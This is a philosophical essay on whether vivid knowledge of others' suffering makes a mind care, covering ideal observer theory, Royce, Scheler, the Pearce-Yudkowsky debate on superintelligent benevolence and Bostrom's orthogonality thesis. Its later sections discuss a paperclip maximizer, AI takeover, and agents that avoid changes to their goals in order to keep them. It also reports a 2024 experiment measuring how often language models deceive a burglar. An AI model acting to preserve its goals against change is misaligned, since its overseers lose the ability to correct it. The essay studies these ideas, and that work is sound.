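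Rabinowicz also points out that taking turns could change what people owe each other. If everyone in a group will at some point be able to make a sacrifice for the others, each may have a duty to make it because the others will do the same. It is less clear that someone has this duty if he is the only one who will ever be able to make such a sacrifice. So what would be right in a world where people swapped places may not be right in ours.

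Rabinowicz's objection to Vendler also applies to Zuboff and Kolak, even though they don't ask anyone to pretend. If the subject we share is only the immediacy of experience, it has none of the memories, plans or attachments that people usually want to preserve. Someone convinced that he would live on as the cyclist might take no comfort in that. He could decide that being the same subject matters less than he had supposed, and so care less about his own future. Even ordinary identity doesn't guarantee concern, since people smoke knowing that they will be the ones who cough later.

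Helping also requires some distinction between people, since even an impartial agent has to know who needs help. *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* (May 2011) examines the theory that empathy leads people to help by blurring the distinction between self and other. A woman who helped a man because she believed she also existed in his body would be acting from self-interest, and May thinks it very implausible that ordinary people believe this. If she could not tell herself from him at all, her motive would be neither selfish nor altruistic, but it would not explain why she helped him.

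Zuboff and Gyges could agree about everything the stranger would feel and still disagree about whether it would happen to Gyges. To change Gyges's mind, Zuboff would have to persuade him of a further claim about what a person is. Gyges might then spare the stranger, or he might stop caring what happens to Gyges.

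## Could one mind take in everyone's experiences, and would it stay impartial?

Perhaps the driver and Gyges stay partial because they each know about only one other person, the cyclist and the stranger, and a mind that knew what every experience is like would have to weigh them all equally. Roderick Firth described such a mind in his 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". In his theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine anything that happens, including what people go through, as vividly as if it were there.

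Firth also required the observer to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent (Sayre-McCord 1994, *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*). He described a disinterested observer as "entirely lacking in particular interests" and a dispassionate one as "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Firth requires both omnipercipience, which is vivid knowledge of everyone's experiences, and disinterestedness. If omnipercipience made a mind impartial, the second requirement would be unnecessary. Definitions sometimes contain redundant conditions, so his list doesn't prove that he thought such knowledge was insufficient. But he would have had reason to think so. An omnipercipient father could picture every child's hunger perfectly and might still feed his own child first, in which case he would not be disinterested.

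Firth's conditions don't make the observer kind, since impartiality doesn't guarantee benevolence. Williams (1985) objects in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that an observer with no motive besides impartiality might as well frustrate as many preferences as possible. Firth says the observer is "otherwise normal", but normal people are kind partly because they have emotions. We could add compassion to Firth's conditions, but then the observer would be benevolent by definition, not because of what it knows.

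It is also unclear whether a mind without emotions could be omnipercipient. The observer may need to be capable of grieving to imagine grief as vividly as a mourner feels it. If so, nothing could meet all of Firth's conditions; otherwise, a mind can represent grief perfectly without feeling any.

### Learning what three people feel

Suppose a plane hits turbulence. A woman who has never flown before is certain she is about to die, while the pilot is bored. The pilot could climb to smoother air, but that would make a businessman miss his connection. The woman's desire for the pilot to climb has a strength of 8, and the businessman's desire for him not to has a strength of 5, so an impartial agent would have him climb. How could one mind come to know these experiences well enough to decide?

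One mind might have everyone's experiences at once. But the woman is terrified because she believes the plane will crash, and the pilot knows that it won't. If the mind keeps their experiences separate, it can have both accurately, but it doesn't compare them. It would then be like the single subject that Zuboff believes in, who has everyone's experiences in separate brains. If the mind combines the experiences, the pilot's knowledge changes the terror, because the mind can't be certain of dying while knowing that there is no danger.

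In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who imagined the two gods) suggested a way to weigh an act's effects on several people. We should imagine that we are going to live all their lives, one after another. Someone about to live as both the woman and the businessman would accept the missed connection to escape the terror.

But she would choose this out of prudence, as would the person in Hare's similar suggestion, who occupies every role in turn. She could even choose it from the two numbers alone, without knowing what either experience was like. The businessman expects to live only his own life, so he has no such reason.

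A mind might instead live through the lives first, to learn about them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that we cannot get this kind of knowledge even about our own possible lives. He was attacking the theory that what is good for a person is whatever she would prefer if fully informed. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, his argument relies on the claims that we can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make us unable to experience another without bias.

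In the plane example, the mind's bias depends on whose life it lives first. If it lives as the pilot first and remembers it, it will go through the woman's turbulence knowing that planes withstand far worse. Her terror might shrink from 8 to 2, and the mind would then keep the plane low for the businessman's sake. If it lives as the woman first, it feels her terror in full, but then it goes through the pilot's career remembering the day it expected to die, so it never learns what it is like to be bored by turbulence.

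Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is to erase the mind's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. The mind would then feel both the terror and the boredom as the people living those lives do. But when the memories returned, it would look back on the terror knowing that the plane landed, and might find it slightly comic. Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the mind insane.

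The mind could decide to trust the judgments it made at the time, so that the terror counts as 8 again. But it made those judgments at different times, when it had different characters, and it still has to combine them. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this to the problem of measuring different people's preferences on one scale. Putting all the lives into one memory doesn't solve that problem.

Finally, the mind might rely on reports instead of living anyone's life. Sobel objects, according to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, that experiences may contain information we cannot get any other way, as Mary's first sight of red seems to. Anton Tupa replied in a 2006 thesis that he doesn't see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". He thinks we could assess a life perfectly well from facts about it. If he is right, a mind could learn from reports that the woman's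 fear outweighs the businessman's inconvenience. But it would then have only knowledge it could get from a file, and we wouldn't expect that to make a selfish person care.

Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, added two practical worries in 1995, that learning enough would take many lifetimes and that our judgments of what is good might keep changing as we learned more. Gwern answers that these are human limitations that a sufficiently powerful agent need not share. That is a fair reply to Loeb's point about time, and perhaps to Sobel's about insanity. But a mind could not believe it is about to die while remembering that it survived, however powerful it was. And the less a mind resembles ours, the less reason we have to expect it to respond to suffering as we do.

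### From one's own possible lives to other people's

Sobel, Loeb and Connie Rosati, who published a similar critique in 1995, all wrote about a person's own possible lives, but the difficulty about ignorance applies at least as strongly to other people's lives. My possible selves share my parents and my early childhood, while strangers may have held beliefs incompatible with mine for as long as they can remember. For example, a mind that knows whether God exists cannot have both a believer's confidence and an atheist's.

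Some philosophers describe "quasi-memories", which are like memories except that the experience may have been somebody else's. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, explains that from a quasi-memory of doing something I can infer only that somebody did it, not whether that person was me. So one mind could in principle recall the woman's terror and the businessman's impatience without believing that it had been either of them, though the recollections would still affect one another.

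In one way, Harsanyi's utilitarian has an easier task than Sobel's agent. The agent has to rank whole lives, while the utilitarian needs to compare only gains and losses, and many of these comparisons are easy. A commenter on Gwern's post imagines that Alice spends a day reading a good book while Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can tell that Bob's day is worse without living both. Stephen Campbell argued in 2006 that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, just as we can compare ice cream flavours well enough to choose one. Sobel's argument therefore casts doubt on perfect knowledge of everyone's experiences as a standard for impartial judgment, but it doesn't show that such judgment is impossible.

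Distortion also matters only if there is a fact to get right. David Enoch pointed out in 2005 that we check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. There is a fact about how frightened the woman was, so a mind that recalls her terror as a 3 is mistaken. But there may be no fact about whether the pilot's life is better than hers. If there isn't, two minds that lived both lives in different orders could disagree without either being wrong.

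Rosati argues that an advisor who could fully appreciate very different lives would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one. Norlin explains the argument by contrasting two choices. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were. The other choice is between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", and a person normally has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either one fully. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that we could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

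An advisor on what is good for me may reasonably keep some of my character, but any trace of one person's character would bias an observer of everyone. Rosati's chameleon may therefore seem ideal as that observer, but it would still have to decide whether the plane should climb.

Rosati also doubts that a person would care what such an advisor wanted. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but the woman herself may have no empathy. She might then be no more moved by the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self.

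Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) defends full-information theories against Rosati. According to Gwern's summary, Beaulieu argues that one mind with enough memory could appreciate very different viewpoints, and that we should welcome the changes new information makes to our desires. We might well welcome them in this woman's case. But the process has given her a capacity for empathy as well as facts about her friends, so if she becomes kinder, we can't attribute that to the facts alone.

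### Williams's World Agent

Williams thinks that Hare's ideal thinker has no standpoint from which to decide. Once it has copied everyone's preferences, it becomes what he calls the World Agent, a single agent with everybody's projects. Williams says that anyone with so many conflicting projects would be, "to put it mildly", in bad shape. An ordinary person who wants both to drink and to stay sober can use her values to decide which desire she would rather act on. The World Agent would need such values to weigh its preferences, but it has too many of those as well, because it has also taken on everyone's values.

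A defender could reply that the World Agent needs only a rule, such as adding up the preferences and acting on the total. This would give a definite answer, but the impartiality would come from the rule, as it did for the teacher and his students. Williams also argues that these preferences make sense together only if we remember that they belong to different people. The woman's wish for the plane to climb and the businessman's wish for it to stay low are sensible as the wishes of two passengers, but look like confusion in a single mind.

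Williams also objects to how Hare treats mistakes. If I identify completely with the woman, I should share her false belief that the plane will crash, along with any wish that depends on it. Yet Hare counts only the preferences that people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, so he corrects any such wish after taking it on. Williams remarks that "benevolence gets credentials from sympathy and passes them on to paternalism". Hare could still count her wish to stop being terrified, which needs no correction. But the World Agent must use its own view of the facts to tell which of her wishes need correcting, so it cannot have fully become her.

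Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss an alternative, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that doesn't require a single all-knowing mind. To find out what is good for a person, we would simulate many versions of her and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This requires no amnesia and gives us a way to combine their views. But no member could compare her own life with all the others, and if most of the possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". A parliament representing different people would give them equal influence only if its designer gave them equal votes.

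### An observer that nobody can consult

Even if an ideal observer is possible, it may be of no use to us. Sayre-McCord argues that David Hume, whom many philosophers read as an early ideal observer theorist, had a more modest standard in mind. On this reading, we judge a person's character by sympathizing with the people who deal with him and considering how such a character usually affects them. An ideal observer would instead respond to all of the character's actual effects on everyone, however remote. Sayre-McCord objects that we cannot begin to anticipate these responses. If two people disagree about whether one bad flight will leave the woman with a lifelong phobia, they will also disagree about how the observer would react, so appealing to the observer cannot settle their disagreement. An observer that felt the pain of every creature would be even harder to predict, since nobody has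 felt anything like that.

In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) replies that we can predict reactions without sharing the point of view behind them. For example, we can work out how a bat will behave without using echolocation ourselves. Ideal observer theory says what makes acts right and does not tell anyone to imagine being omniscient. To predict the observer's approval, we can look to admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless. Day gave great weight to other people's suffering and none to the motion of distant comets, and Kawall sees no reason why an ideal observer would differ.

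This is a good answer to the objection that we could never know what the observer would approve of. But Day is a good guide because she was both compassionate and well informed, and the version of the theory Kawall sets out makes the observer virtuous by definition. We can learn much less from her about an observer that merely knows everything.

### Does the observer have to feel it all?

A mind that felt every pain at full strength could probably not weigh anything, just as a person in agony cannot reason carefully. The best reply for the ideal observer is that it can represent a pain accurately without feeling it at full strength. An example from Williams, although he uses it against Hare, shows that someone can know how strong a desire would be without having one of the same strength. Williams knows that if his house were on fire, he would want with the greatest possible intensity to get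 his family and himself out. His present preference about this leads him to take precautions, but it is much weaker, and he thinks it would be irrational for it to be as strong.

The observer is much easier to believe in if it feels everything faintly, say at one hundredth of its real strength. The woman's wish for the plane to climb becomes 0.08 and the businessman's opposing wish becomes 0.05. The proportions are unchanged, so an observer with no other preferences would still have the plane climb. But the copies are so faint that almost any wish of the observer's own could outweigh them. Firth excludes only interests in particular people or things, so the observer could still have a mild general liking for punctuality. If that liking had a strength of 0.04, the total for staying low would be 0.09, so the plane would stay low and the woman would remain terrified.

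The businessman has a much stronger wish of his own, with a strength of 5. If he represents the woman's terror as accurately and as faintly as the observer does, he feels her wish at only 0.08. He can know that her wish has a strength of 8 and still want the plane to stay low. If a mind can model a feeling without having it at all, even the 0.08 might disappear.

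## Could an agent understand suffering completely and not care?

The American philosopher Josiah Royce's *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885) implies that if the businessman still wants the plane to stay low, he does not really know what the frightened woman wants. If Royce is right, anyone who accurately represents another person's suffering, even an amoralist, already wants it to stop, so Hare's argument about the word "ought" is unnecessary.

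### Royce on repeating another person's will

Royce thinks that to know somebody else wants something, I have to repeat that person's will in my own mind, however faintly, and not just watch the person. Part of his evidence is psychological. Thinking about a yawn can start one, and an excited man who imagines a conversation may begin talking aloud. Alexander Bain had explained such cases by proposing that imagining an act faintly excites the same nerves as performing it. Royce adds that the point holds for any mind, whatever its nerves are like, and asks, "What represents a Will but a Will?" On this view, if I have reproduced your will in myself, I also want what you want.

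Royce reached this view by thinking about moral scepticism. He says that a sceptic who cannot choose between two ideals hesitates because, for a moment, the sceptic holds both. The conflict is now inside him, so he wants it to end. Royce concludes that the sceptic should act as if he and his neighbour were one being with both sets of aims. Royce also makes a simpler claim about pain: "To realize another's pain as pain is to cease to desire it".

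Royce imagines a reader who objects that he has always believed his neighbours were real and has stayed selfish anyway. Royce answers that this reader believed in his neighbours enough to fear or use them, but forgot they were real whenever he had to act. In Royce's view, even a man who enjoys hurting an enemy enjoys the tears and submission without taking in the pain itself.

Royce doubts that anyone can keep this insight for long. That makes his claim hard to test on people, because he can say that any well-informed person who acts selfishly has lost the insight. But an idealized agent need not forget anything, so if Royce is right, it should always care.

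The evidence about yawning only weakly supports Royce's view. A detective can work out that a burglar wants the silver without feeling any urge to take it. Even if Royce is right that the detective must have a faint copy of the urge, the copy may be too weak to affect what the detective does.

It is also unclear why someone with two conflicting wills should want to harmonize them. A smoker resisting a craving doesn't want a compromise that is fair to the craving. Similarly, the driver could feel the cyclist's wish conflicting with his own and simply hope it goes away.

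Royce himself did not think all wrongdoing comes from ignorance. He says people can want anything and know very well that they want it. He also admits that he cannot stop someone from staying blind on purpose, and that the insight comes only to people who already want to know the truth about conflicting claims.

### A superintelligence that feels what you feel

The British philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, makes a similar claim about minds far more intelligent than ours. He starts with an obvious counterexample, sociopaths, who know their victims suffer and don't care. He replies that representation comes in degrees, and that a mind may be good at representing the structure of other minds but bad at representing what their experiences are like. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would be excellent at both.

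Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own body. He imagines a mind that shares all of every creature's feelings in this way. It would understand your thoughts and feelings better than you do, and he argues that it could not wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own.

Pearce says that such a mind might turn your matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel", and he finds it unclear why it would want meat-eating apes like us to go on existing in our present form. A mind that feels your pain has a reason to end it, but may have no reason to respect your plans. It also wouldn't object to moving the bicycle if the cyclist never noticed.

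Pearce also thinks that people who could read each other's minds today would mostly find it traumatic, because so many of our thoughts are ill-natured, and that most relationships would collapse. He attributes this to human limitations that a superintelligence would not share. But by his account, knowing more about other people's minds can make ordinary people like them less.

In a comment on Pearce's essay, G Gordon Worley III objects that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model other minds as humans do, by reusing the machinery it models itself with. If it used separate machinery, it might have no reason to feel anything when it predicted that someone was in pain.

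### The cruel man

The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) thought that knowledge of suffering could serve cruelty as well as kindness. As Throop and Zahavi report in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, he held that a person can empathize with someone and remain indifferent, and that cruelty requires empathy. Someone who leaves a dog in a hot car may not have thought about the dog. A cruel man wants the dog to suffer and enjoys its suffering, so he has to be able to tell that it is distressed and not just bored. Throop and Zahavi add the case of an interrogator who reads faces well and uses this skill to find out what hurts.

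Scheler could say this because he did not think that grasping a feeling means having it. His older contemporary Theodor Lipps held a view closer to Royce's. According to Lipps, when I see a disgusted face I tend to imitate it, the imitation makes me feel disgust, and I then attribute the disgust to the other person. On this account, I can recognize in others only what I have already felt myself. Scheler, Edmund Husserl and Edith Stein replied that we perceive other people's feelings directly, as when we see sorrow in someone's tears. In an example from Throop and Zahavi, the victim of a furious attacker can see the fury clearly without becoming furious, and is more likely to be frightened.

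On Scheler's account, empathy is a special kind of feeling that makes us aware of an emotion without being an emotion itself. Some philosophers have doubted that this is coherent, but *I Feel You* defends it. Even if it is coherent, Pearce can reply that noticing a feeling isn't the same as knowing it completely. An onlooker can see that a woman in labour is in pain without learning what the pain is like. Scheler's examples show that someone can know enough about pain to enjoy causing it, but not that someone could know everything about it and still enjoy causing it.

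Scheler raises another difficulty in *Wesen und Formen der Sympathie*, his book on the nature of sympathy. Suppose A delights in B's misfortune. Someone who shares A's feelings will share the delight, because fellow-feeling doesn't depend on whether a feeling is a good one to have. Someone who loves A may instead be sad that A can enjoy such a thing.

Pearce's superintelligence would share the feelings of tormentors as well as victims. If a victim suffered with a strength of 9 and one tormentor enjoyed it with a strength of 3, a mind that felt both would want the torment to stop. If ten onlookers each enjoyed it that much, their pleasure would total 30, and the mind might let the torment continue. A superintelligence could probably entertain the crowd harmlessly, but if it could not, sharing everyone's feelings would not protect the victim.

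### The paperclip maximizer

In 2013 Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this on the online forum LessWrong, starting from the example of Jane, who prefers to eat a burger. Pearce compared her mild preference with a cow's strong preference not to have its throat cut. He held that if Jane knew both perspectives perfectly, she could not disregard the cow's, so choosing the burger showed a lack of understanding as well as of kindness. Yudkowsky answered that Jane need not have any false beliefs, because she could know everything about the cow and still choose the action that gets her the most burgers.

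Yudkowsky's main example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that predicts the outcome of each available action, estimates how many paperclips would result, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If it needs to know, it can work out how much you want to be happy and why you write papers about how hard happiness is to describe. But this knowledge affects its choice only if it changes the expected number of paperclips. Yudkowsky argued that if a machine can calculate which actions lead to more paperclips, somebody can connect that calculation to its controls. To rule out such a machine, Pearce would have to show that the calculation is impossible for anything that doesn't care about suffering.

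Yudkowsky also offered an explanation of why it seems that suffering must matter to everyone. He thinks happiness feels desirable because part of what we experience as happiness is our own brain's instruction to pursue it. We can't recognize it as an instruction, so we mistake the desirability for a property of happiness itself. When we imagine another mind that knows what happiness is like, we unknowingly give it the same instruction, so we imagine that it wants happiness too.

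*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes Yudkowsky on a similar mistake. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that an insect would too.

Yudkowsky said he had held Pearce's view in 1996 and gave it up in 2003, when he thought he understood where the feeling of desirability came from. His explanation is speculative, and a belief can be true even if we can explain why our brains produce it. But if he is right, we would have the intuition that suffering matters to every mind whether or not it does, so the intuition is poor evidence.

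Pearce said that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". Another participant replied that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips simply hasn't understood how appealing they are. Yudkowsky made the same point more carefully, arguing that if you can't know a feeling without being motivated by it, then you can't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer without also wanting paperclips above everything else.

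Pearce partly accepted this. He said that a superintelligence would be entitled to put its own anguish first if the thought of too few paperclips caused it anguish far beyond anything humans can feel. This fits his view that every feeling should count according to its strength. But his view then implies that a superintelligence could understand our suffering perfectly, weigh it impartially, and still turn our cities into paperclips.

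### Has the sadist misunderstood?

One participant in the exchange wrote that he had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it partly because he knew they were suffering. Whatever ants feel, this is a first-person account of the kind of cruelty Scheler described.

Pearce replied that the man had misrepresented what the ants were going through. He compared the man to someone with an electrode in the part of the brain that produces amusement. When the current is on, this person finds everything funny, even his own child drowning. The funniness seems to him to be part of what he sees, but the drowning isn't funny, so he is wrong about it. Panic isn't pleasant for anyone who is panicking, so Pearce thinks a person who enjoys watching it is also wrong about its nature. Royce said much the same about the man who enjoys his enemy's tears.

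The comparison leaves out how selective sadists are. The man with the electrode laughs at everything, but a sadist would feel cheated if he learned that his victim had taken a painkiller. He enjoys the victim's panic because he believes, correctly, that it is horrible for the victim.

People show a milder form of this when they play games. In a discussion of empathy among AI researchers, one commenter describes nearly losing a strategy game, turning it around at the last minute, and chuckling as he imagines his opponent's dismay. He says he has his own reaction to the dismay he simulates, and he doubts a more accurate simulation would change it. Pearce would presumably say that a perfect simulation would be unpleasant enough to stop the chuckling. It might, but a player could also enjoy winning while knowing exactly how much his opponent hates to lose.

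If Pearce treats every failure to care as proof of a failure to understand, nothing could count against his thesis. Another participant tested this by describing a "cow Satan" who has experienced slaughter in a perfect simulation, has studied the subject for centuries, and still gives the cow's preference no weight. Pearce answered that such a being is impossible because the idea contains a hidden contradiction. But to show this, he has to say what the being doesn't know without relying on the fact that it doesn't care.

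We could test whether cow Satan understands a cow's fear by checking whether he can predict what the cow would give up to escape, distinguish this fear from every similar one, and recognize it when he undergoes it again. If he passes every such test and Pearce still says that he hasn't understood, then caring is part of what Pearce means by "understanding". Pearce's thesis would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what a well-informed agent will do.

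But Pearce can also make a claim that could turn out to be false. He can say that no mind could pass all these tests without having a copy of the fear, or have that copy without wanting the fear to stop.

### Is the motive part of the feeling?

This claim combines two ideas that another participant in the exchange separated. One is that motivation is part of what suffering is, so nobody could suffer without wanting it to end. The other is that nobody can know suffering fully without undergoing it. The table shows what follows from accepting both ideas, only one, or neither.

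| Is wanting it to stop part of suffering? | Must one undergo suffering to know it fully? | What full knowledge brings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An aversion, at least to one's own copy of the suffering |
| Yes | No | Knowledge of the sufferer's aversion, perhaps without sharing it |
| No | Yes | A copy of the feeling, perhaps without minding it |
| No | No | Perhaps neither the feeling nor the aversion |

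Pearce needs both answers to be yes, while Yudkowsky needs only one of them to be no.

Hare made aversion part of suffering by definition, but a definition can't establish whether someone could have the feeling without the motive. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels exactly like ours but doesn't affect his behaviour in the usual way. Some philosophers would say that the madman's state isn't pain if it doesn't tend to make him avoid it.

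On whether feelings and motives can separate, Pearce and Yudkowsky each suggested an answer that helps the other's case. Pearce provided evidence that they can, saying that heroin can produce pure bliss without desire and that interfering with different chemical systems in the brain can produce desire without pleasure. If someone can be blissful without wanting anything, it is more plausible that someone could be in agony without wanting it to end. Yudkowsky was more inclined to think that feelings and motives go together. He doubted that a state could be rewarding unless it created some preference for repeating it, and he pointed out that heroin users want more once the drug has worn off.

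They disagreed more directly about whether one must undergo a feeling to know it. Yudkowsky thought that knowing something means being able to rule out ways the world might be, and so to predict what will happen. In his view, the paperclip maximizer can do this by modelling the parts of a brain. He thought that if knowing a feeling required an agent to rebuild its own mind so that the feeling controlled the agent, a powerful agent would not need that knowledge.

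An objector asked whether a machine that knows which stimulus produces which response also knows that pain hurts. This is the problem of Mary and the colour red, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't solve it. The machine might well lack something that every sufferer has. But it may also be possible to represent one kind of experience accurately with another, as a map can use colour to show a mountain's height. The machine would then know what the pain is like without being in pain.

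Answering yes to both questions would still not establish Pearce's conclusion. The paperclip maximizer might simulate a person in such detail that the simulation itself suffers, which Yudkowsky thought quite likely because the machine would have no reason to avoid it. The simulated person would want the pain to stop but would have no control over what the machine does, so the machine would keep making paperclips. One participant compared the machine to a rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which doesn't change direction to avoid hitting someone's head.

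Pearce could say that only part of the machine has understood the suffering, but the rest can access everything that part knows, including how bad the pain is and what the sufferer would give to be rid of it. Pearce also has to explain why the pain would influence the whole machine, and why the machine would then help the sufferer instead of just switching off the simulation.

### Can a very intelligent agent have any goal?

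According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a general version of Yudkowsky's view, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

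The orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have beliefs that motivate it to be kind but have a much stronger desire for paperclips. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires.

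Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates how little this includes with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

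Bostrom similarly suggests that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but that an agent could be superintelligent in his sense without the faculty needed to grasp them. So Pearce and Bostrom can both be right. In reply to Worley, a defender of Pearce's thesis accepted that an AI with no feelings could take over the world. He said only that it would not count as full-spectrum, because it could not explore what experiences are like.

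Pearce's thesis therefore gives us reason to feel safe only from agents that have the kind of understanding he describes. An agent might never need that understanding, even to outwit people. It would have to predict what they will do, but a chess player can predict an opponent's moves without knowing how the opponent feels.

An agent might also avoid this understanding deliberately. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal have a reason to keep that goal, since they are more likely to achieve it if they still want it. Pearce suggested that a paperclip maximizer that discovered bliss might give up all its paperclips to create more of it. If the maximizer learned this in advance, it would see the discovery as a threat to the supply of paperclips and would have reason to avoid bliss, just as Yudkowsky has reason to avoid heroin.

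Some agents would not resist a change in their values. Bostrom notes that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate, and that people often seem happy to let their values drift. A person who hoped to become kinder might welcome a vivid understanding of other people's suffering because it would change her. But she would have cared about becoming kinder before she understood their suffering.

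### Would a brain that learns come to care by default?

These arguments are about what is possible for minds in general. Some researchers have asked whether the way brains ordinarily learn would make them care about others without any special mechanism for it. Beren Millidge argues that it would in a 2023 essay, "Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models". Steven Byrnes rejects this argument in *Against empathy-by-default*.

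Millidge points out that a brain can't try every situation to see whether it is rewarding, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good a new situation would be from its similarity to familiar ones. A brain that understands the world efficiently will also represent similar situations in similar ways. It may use much of the same neural code for "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged". If the reward model has learned that the first is good, it will tend to rate the second as good too, even if the brain's built-in rewards are purely selfish. Millidge thinks this is the origin of empathy, and that evolution later strengthened it in some cases and weakened it in others, for instance towards rivals.

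Byrnes agrees that the two thoughts overlap but thinks learning soon separates their values. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta, until she tastes it or someone tells her it isn't tofu. After that, how much she likes one doesn't affect how much she likes the other. Byrnes argues that "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are at least as easy to tell apart as tofu and feta, since I get full only when I am the one eating.

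A simple calculation shows the disagreement. Suppose a brain predicts reward by adding one number for "somebody is eating tofu" and another for "that somebody is me". It has eaten tofu only when alone, and the reward was 10 each time. Any two numbers that add up to 10 fit this experience. If the brain splits the 10 equally, it expects a reward of 5 from watching Ahmed eat tofu. That expectation is empathy in Millidge's sense. When the brain then watches Ahmed eat, it tastes nothing and gets a reward of 0. The only numbers that fit both experiences are 0 for "somebody is eating tofu" and 10 for "that somebody is me", so the empathy disappears.

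One commenter suggested that the reward from Ahmed's meal might not be 0. In a very social species, the young depend on others, so another animal's good mood may predict that they will get fed. If watching Ahmed eat brought a reward of 2, the brain would settle on 2 and 8, and some concern would remain. Byrnes replied that such lessons don't last once the circumstances change. For example, driving was dangerous and illegal for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough.

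Byrnes seems to be right that overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others can't alone explain why people endure torture for each other. He thinks human empathy depends on mechanisms that evolved for it, which may make use of that overlap. If so, a vivid understanding of suffering could move most people, but only because they have those mechanisms. A mind without them could understand suffering just as vividly and feel no concern.

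Their debate also reverses the connection Royce and Pearce saw between knowledge and concern. In Millidge's account, the brain cares about Ahmed because it has partly confused him with itself. As it learns to tell the two apart, it makes fewer such mistakes and, unless something else intervenes, cares less about him.

### Training a machine to blur self and other

Byrnes notes that the researcher Marc Carauleanu has made claims similar to Millidge's. In 2024 Carauleanu and several colleagues tried to produce the overlap deliberately in language models. They trained the model to have similar internal activity for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or somebody else.

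They tested the models with a story in which Bob wants to steal something from the model's house. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one. In the story, the model wants Bob to take the cheap one and has to tell him which room to go to. One small model sent him to the wrong room 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards.

A model that tells Bob, a burglar, where the valuables are is being honest but not obviously kind. It may have adopted Bob's goal, or it may have become worse at tracking whose goal is whose. Either way, the training worked by changing how the model represents Bob, not by teaching it anything about what his life is like. A drug might similarly change how a person feels about strangers.

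To test Royce's or Pearce's claim, researchers would have to leave an agent's goals alone and teach it more and more about what other beings feel. They would then check that it had learned this, using tests that don't depend on its being kind, and see whether it treated those beings any better.

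## What happens when real people learn what others feel?

For decades, psychologists have shown people someone in distress, varied how they think about that person, and recorded what they then feel or do. These experiments are only a rough version of the test in question, because nobody has taught an agent everything about what other beings feel and then watched how it treats them.

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has run many of these experiments to test whether people ever help someone purely for that person's sake. He suspected that they do when they feel empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes as an emotion felt for someone in need. It involves feeling sorry for the person and wanting things to go better for them. Someone can work out what another person feels, or even share the feeling, without feeling this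 concern.

### Taking someone else's electric shocks

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks while she did a memory task. Elaine was really an actor on videotape. She looked very uncomfortable, and explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew they could leave if they refused, while others knew they would have to keep watching. Batson also gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made Elaine seem either very similar to the student or very different. He expected the students to feel more empathic concern if Elaine seemed similar to them. The table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

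| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |

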